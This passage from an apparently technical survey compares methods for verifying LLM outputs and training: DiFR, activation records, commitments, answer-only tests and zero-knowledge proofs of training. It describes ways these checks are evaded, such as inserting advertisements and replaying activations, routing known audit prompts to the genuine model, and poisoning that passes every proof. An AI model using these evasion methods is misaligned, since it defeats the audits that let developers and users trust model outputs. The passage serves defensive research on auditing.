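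The researchers also audited five public services that offered Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using 2,000 prompts and about half a million tokens for each. Groq's scores were close to those of the uncompressed model, and SiliconFlow's matched the 8-bit compression it advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation format with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of the difference.

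A high score therefore shows only that the service differs from the verifier's reference, which doesn't mean it is worse or dishonest. The choice of reference is sometimes debatable too. For the 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, results from one widely used software library differed from the others about as much as results from a server with compressed working memory did. The verifier has to decide whether to count the library's difference as normal variation.

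Even an innocent difference between a server's answers and the official model's can matter to a developer collecting training data. A student model trained on a faulty server's answers learns the faults, which might look like poisoning in a later comparison with the official teacher.

### Checks that need less access

The full version of DiFR needs the model's weights, the provider's sampling code and the seed. Outsiders can't use it on a closed model, and many teacher models are closed. If the provider doesn't reveal seeds, a verifier with the weights can still check answers generated at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely token. But a dishonest provider could pass this check by cheating only at other temperatures.

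TOPLOC checks the model's internal activations instead of its choice of tokens. *VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that the provider records the 128 largest activations in the final layer every 32 tokens and compresses each record into 258 bytes, or about 16 kilobytes for a 2,000-token answer. The verifier runs the model over the answer and compares its own activations with the provider's records, which requires the weights but no seed. Karvonen and colleagues developed a similar check that detected 4-bit compression from two tokens and needed 25% to 75% less data than TOPLOC.

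Activation checks can miss poisoned text because they show only that the declared model could have processed the text, not that it generated it. A provider could insert an advertisement into an answer, run the declared model over the altered text and send the resulting activations, which would match. The token version of DiFR would catch this because the model would not have generated those words.

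*TensorCommitments* (Baser, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that lets a verifier check a provider's computation without rerunning the model. With each answer, the provider sends a commitment, a short code that fixes its record of the model's activations. The verifier then asks for proofs about selected layers, which fail if the provider tries to change its record after receiving the request. For a Llama 2 model, this added 0.97% to the provider's running time, and verification took 0.12% as long as generating the answer. But the cryptography gives near-certainty only about the commitment. Whether the verifier notices a wrong answer depends on which parts of the record it checks, and Baser and colleagues state that the commitment checks do not establish provenance.

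Other tests use only the answers. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, is designed to catch a provider that quietly sends some requests to a cheaper model. The auditor runs its own copy of the declared model over each answer and measures how unlikely the text is under that model. To allow for differences in providers' sampling settings, the auditor then finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. The test raises an alarm if the number of answers that still look very unusual is higher than the declared model produces under any of 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

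On 26 ordinary, honest services, the false alarm rate was at most 6.9%. When a substitute model wrote 10% of 200 answers, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. Models from other developers were the easiest to detect. In one setting, the substitute was the previous version of the declared model, running on its developer's own platform with default settings. The test never detected it when it wrote 10% of the answers, even with 400 answers, and detected it only 7% of the time when it wrote 25%. A poisoned copy of the declared model could be even more similar to the original than the previous version, so this kind of test would probably miss the copy too.

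| Method | What the verifier needs | Cost | Main source of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiFR, token version | Weights, seed and sampling code | One pass over each checked answer | Small changes can look like normal variation |
| TOPLOC | Weights and the provider's activation records | One pass, plus 258 bytes for every 32 tokens | Accepts text that the model did not write |
| TensorCommitments | Public setup data and the provider's commitments | 0.97% extra for the provider, 0.12% for the verifier | Can miss errors outside the parts it checks |
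| *API-TAIL* | Weights and answers | Under $0.16 and two to eight minutes on one GPU for 200 answers | Up to 6.9% false alarms; misses some close relatives |

Karvonen and colleagues say that a model often reads finished text three to five times as fast as it writes, so one pass to check an answer would take roughly 20% to 33% as much compute time as generating it. Wang and colleagues estimate about 1%, which looks too low for most requests. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and answer, but the verifier has to process the answer too.

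A customer without the model's weights can compare a reseller's answers with those from a service it trusts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) describes a test of this kind that uses at most a few hundred tokens per audit. The test could reveal that a reseller is substituting another model, but it can't show that the trusted service is honest.

Most of these methods assume that the provider cheats to save money. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026) considers a provider that answers with a cheaper model but submits internal records from the model it claims to use. The provider has to run both models, so it saves nothing, but someone trying to poison a student model may be willing to pay for both.

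### How many answers to check

A developer doesn't need to check every answer to catch widespread tampering. Suppose a provider alters 1% of its outputs and a check always recognises an altered one. Each random check then has a 99% chance of landing on a clean answer, so the earlier figure of about 300 tests for a 1% behaviour applies here too. The chance that they find at least one altered answer is

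1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95%

Checks are less likely to catch a provider that alters a smaller share of its outputs. If a provider altered 0.25% of the answers in a dataset, the share that Chaudhari and colleagues poisoned, 300 checks would find an altered answer about 53% of the time. The developer would need about 1,200 checks to reach 95%.

An attacker can also limit the changes to answers about rare inputs, such as questions about one company. If those make up one request in 10,000, 300 random checks have a 3% chance of finding an altered answer, and a 95% chance would take about 30,000 checks. If the auditor writes its own test questions and never mentions the company, no number of checks will find one. An auditor who suspects that answers on a subject were altered has to sample that subject directly, as with a small model's labels.

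The calculation also assumes that the provider doesn't know which answers the auditor will check. *One Token Is Enough* describes providers that recognise published test prompts and send them to the genuine model. Its defence is to write new everyday questions for each audit. A developer collecting training data can do better. Because DiFR works on answers that have already arrived, the developer can collect the whole dataset and then choose at random which answers to check, when the provider can no longer change them. This requires the seeds and settings for all the answers, so the developer has to arrange access to them before it starts collecting.

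No real check is perfectly reliable either. The verifier's sampling settings would have excluded about one in 2,000 tokens from honest Llama servers as too unlikely. One such token therefore proves nothing, but several in the same sentence would be hard to explain by rounding.

### Proving an output without revealing the model

A zero-knowledge proof can show that a declared model produced an output without revealing the model's weights, so the owner of a closed model could use one. The provider first publishes a commitment to the weights, then proves that those weights produced the output from the given prompt. Unlike a statistical test, the proof has no tolerance for deviation that an attacker could exploit.

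The main problem is the time a proof takes. Karvonen and colleagues cite a system that took 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model, and another 986 seconds to prepare the commitment. With a separate proof for each token, a 2,000-token answer would need about 18 days for the proofs and 23 days for the commitments. A single proof covering the finished answer should take far less time, for the same reason that a DiFR verifier needs only one pass.

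Providers can also choose to prove only a sample of their computation. *IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies verifiable computation to a small fraction of requests, which slowed the system by less than 1%. *NanoZK* (2026) proves a model's layers separately, so an auditor can check just some of them. A provider that knows in advance which layers the auditor will check can tamper with the others. The auditor therefore has to choose layers at random, and may need several audits to catch tampering.

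Trusted hardware is an alternative that requires less computation. It runs a program in an isolated part of the processor and signs a statement identifying that program. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (Peng, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) rates its computational overhead as low, but the customer has to trust the hardware's manufacturer. Wang and colleagues also warn of attacks that extract secrets from such hardware by measuring its timing.

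### Proofs of training

None of the methods so far shows how a model came to have its weights. In October 2025, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, described a system that does this for LoRA adapters. Before training starts, the trainer publishes three commitments:

- **The dataset.** The trainer hashes each example together with its source, licence and preparation method, then combines the hashes into a single one. Changing any example would change the final hash.
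- **The starting weights.** Another hash identifies the exact model that the trainer will fine-tune.
- **The rules.** A manifest states the size of the adapter, the learning rate, the optimiser, how the trainer will choose examples, and any limits on the data.

For every training step, the trainer then proves that the examples came from the committed dataset, that it calculated the update by the declared rules, and that the step began with the weights left by the previous one. The last condition prevents the trainer from skipping steps or adding secret ones. The system combines these proofs into a single proof of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can verify in under 0.2 seconds without access to the training examples.

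On a server with up to four GPUs, each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a rank 8 adapter and 31.2 seconds with rank 16. Proving 10,000 steps one after another at 16.8 seconds each would take about 47 hours, though several machines could share the work. The approximations needed for the proofs hardly affected the model, raising its perplexity by 2% to 3%.

Akgül and colleagues do not name the base model or give its size, so it is hard to judge what these times mean for large models. A year later, *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) took 41 to 59 seconds to prove the main operations of a single run of models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, on 512 tokens. A training step also requires calculating the gradients and updating the adapter, and Akgül and colleagues used up to 2,048 tokens. Their base model may have been much smaller than those in *zkLLMPoT*. An earlier protocol,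 *VeriLoRA* (2025), also proves LoRA training one step at a time.

The manifest can also include policy limits. In one experiment, each pass through the data could use at most 600 medical examples and 1,800 safety examples. The trainer proved that it had stayed within such limits without revealing which examples it used. When the researchers secretly changed the learning rate, the proof failed. But category limits depend on how the examples are labeled, so if a supplier labels a poisoned medical example as general, it won't count toward the medical limit.

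Proofs of this kind could also help in federated training. With 200 clients, checking 10% of their steps in each round detected altered learning rates and forbidden data over 99% of the time within two rounds. Such proofs might also show that a client trained its shadow adapter and its real one on the same data, which Safe-FedLLM does not prove.

### Has anyone proved a full distillation run?

No published work appears to have proved both which model and which training produced a provider's output. Balan and colleagues reported in 2025 that nobody had built a pipeline with proofs linking every stage from data to output. In October 2026, Liang and colleagues still called proving the full training of a large language model prohibitively expensive.

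A proof of distillation would have to show that the declared teacher produced each answer or set of logits, that exactly those outputs went into the student's dataset, and that the student trained on them as declared. Akgül and colleagues' system could in principle cover the student's training if the student were a LoRA adapter. But its dataset commitment would accept answers from any source, since the teacher's name would be only a label.

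Liang and colleagues took 131 seconds to prove the main operations of a 13-billion-parameter model on 512 tokens. At that rate, proving 5,000 answers of that length from a teacher would take roughly seven and a half days on similar hardware. This estimate leaves out the operations they did not measure and the random choice of tokens, but it suggests that proving a small distillation run may soon be practical. Proving distillation on millions of answers from a much larger teacher would still take far too long.

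Liang and colleagues propose proving a test result instead of the training. The trainer commits to the finished weights before the auditor chooses the test material, so the trainer can't adjust the model to suit the test. The trainer then proves what score the model achieves, without revealing its weights. The material could include harmful requests, to measure how often the model refuses. Of these methods, this one comes closest to proving something about a model's behaviour, but the result applies only to the inputs the auditor chose.

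### A poisoned model that passes every check

Suppose a contractor adds 25 advertisements for a shop to a training set of 10,000 examples, and the developer doesn't notice. The developer commits to the dataset, trains the model by the declared rules, and produces a valid proof of training and a valid signature on the weights. A provider then runs the model with the declared settings, and the model recommends the shop. A verifier using DiFR finds that the tokens match, because its own copy of the model makes the same recommendation.

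Everyone in this example except the contractor has told the truth. The proofs rule out a different dataset, a secret training step and a substituted model. They don't detect the poison because each check compares what happened with what someone declared, and the declared dataset already contained the poison. The commitment would still help investigators find the advertisements later.
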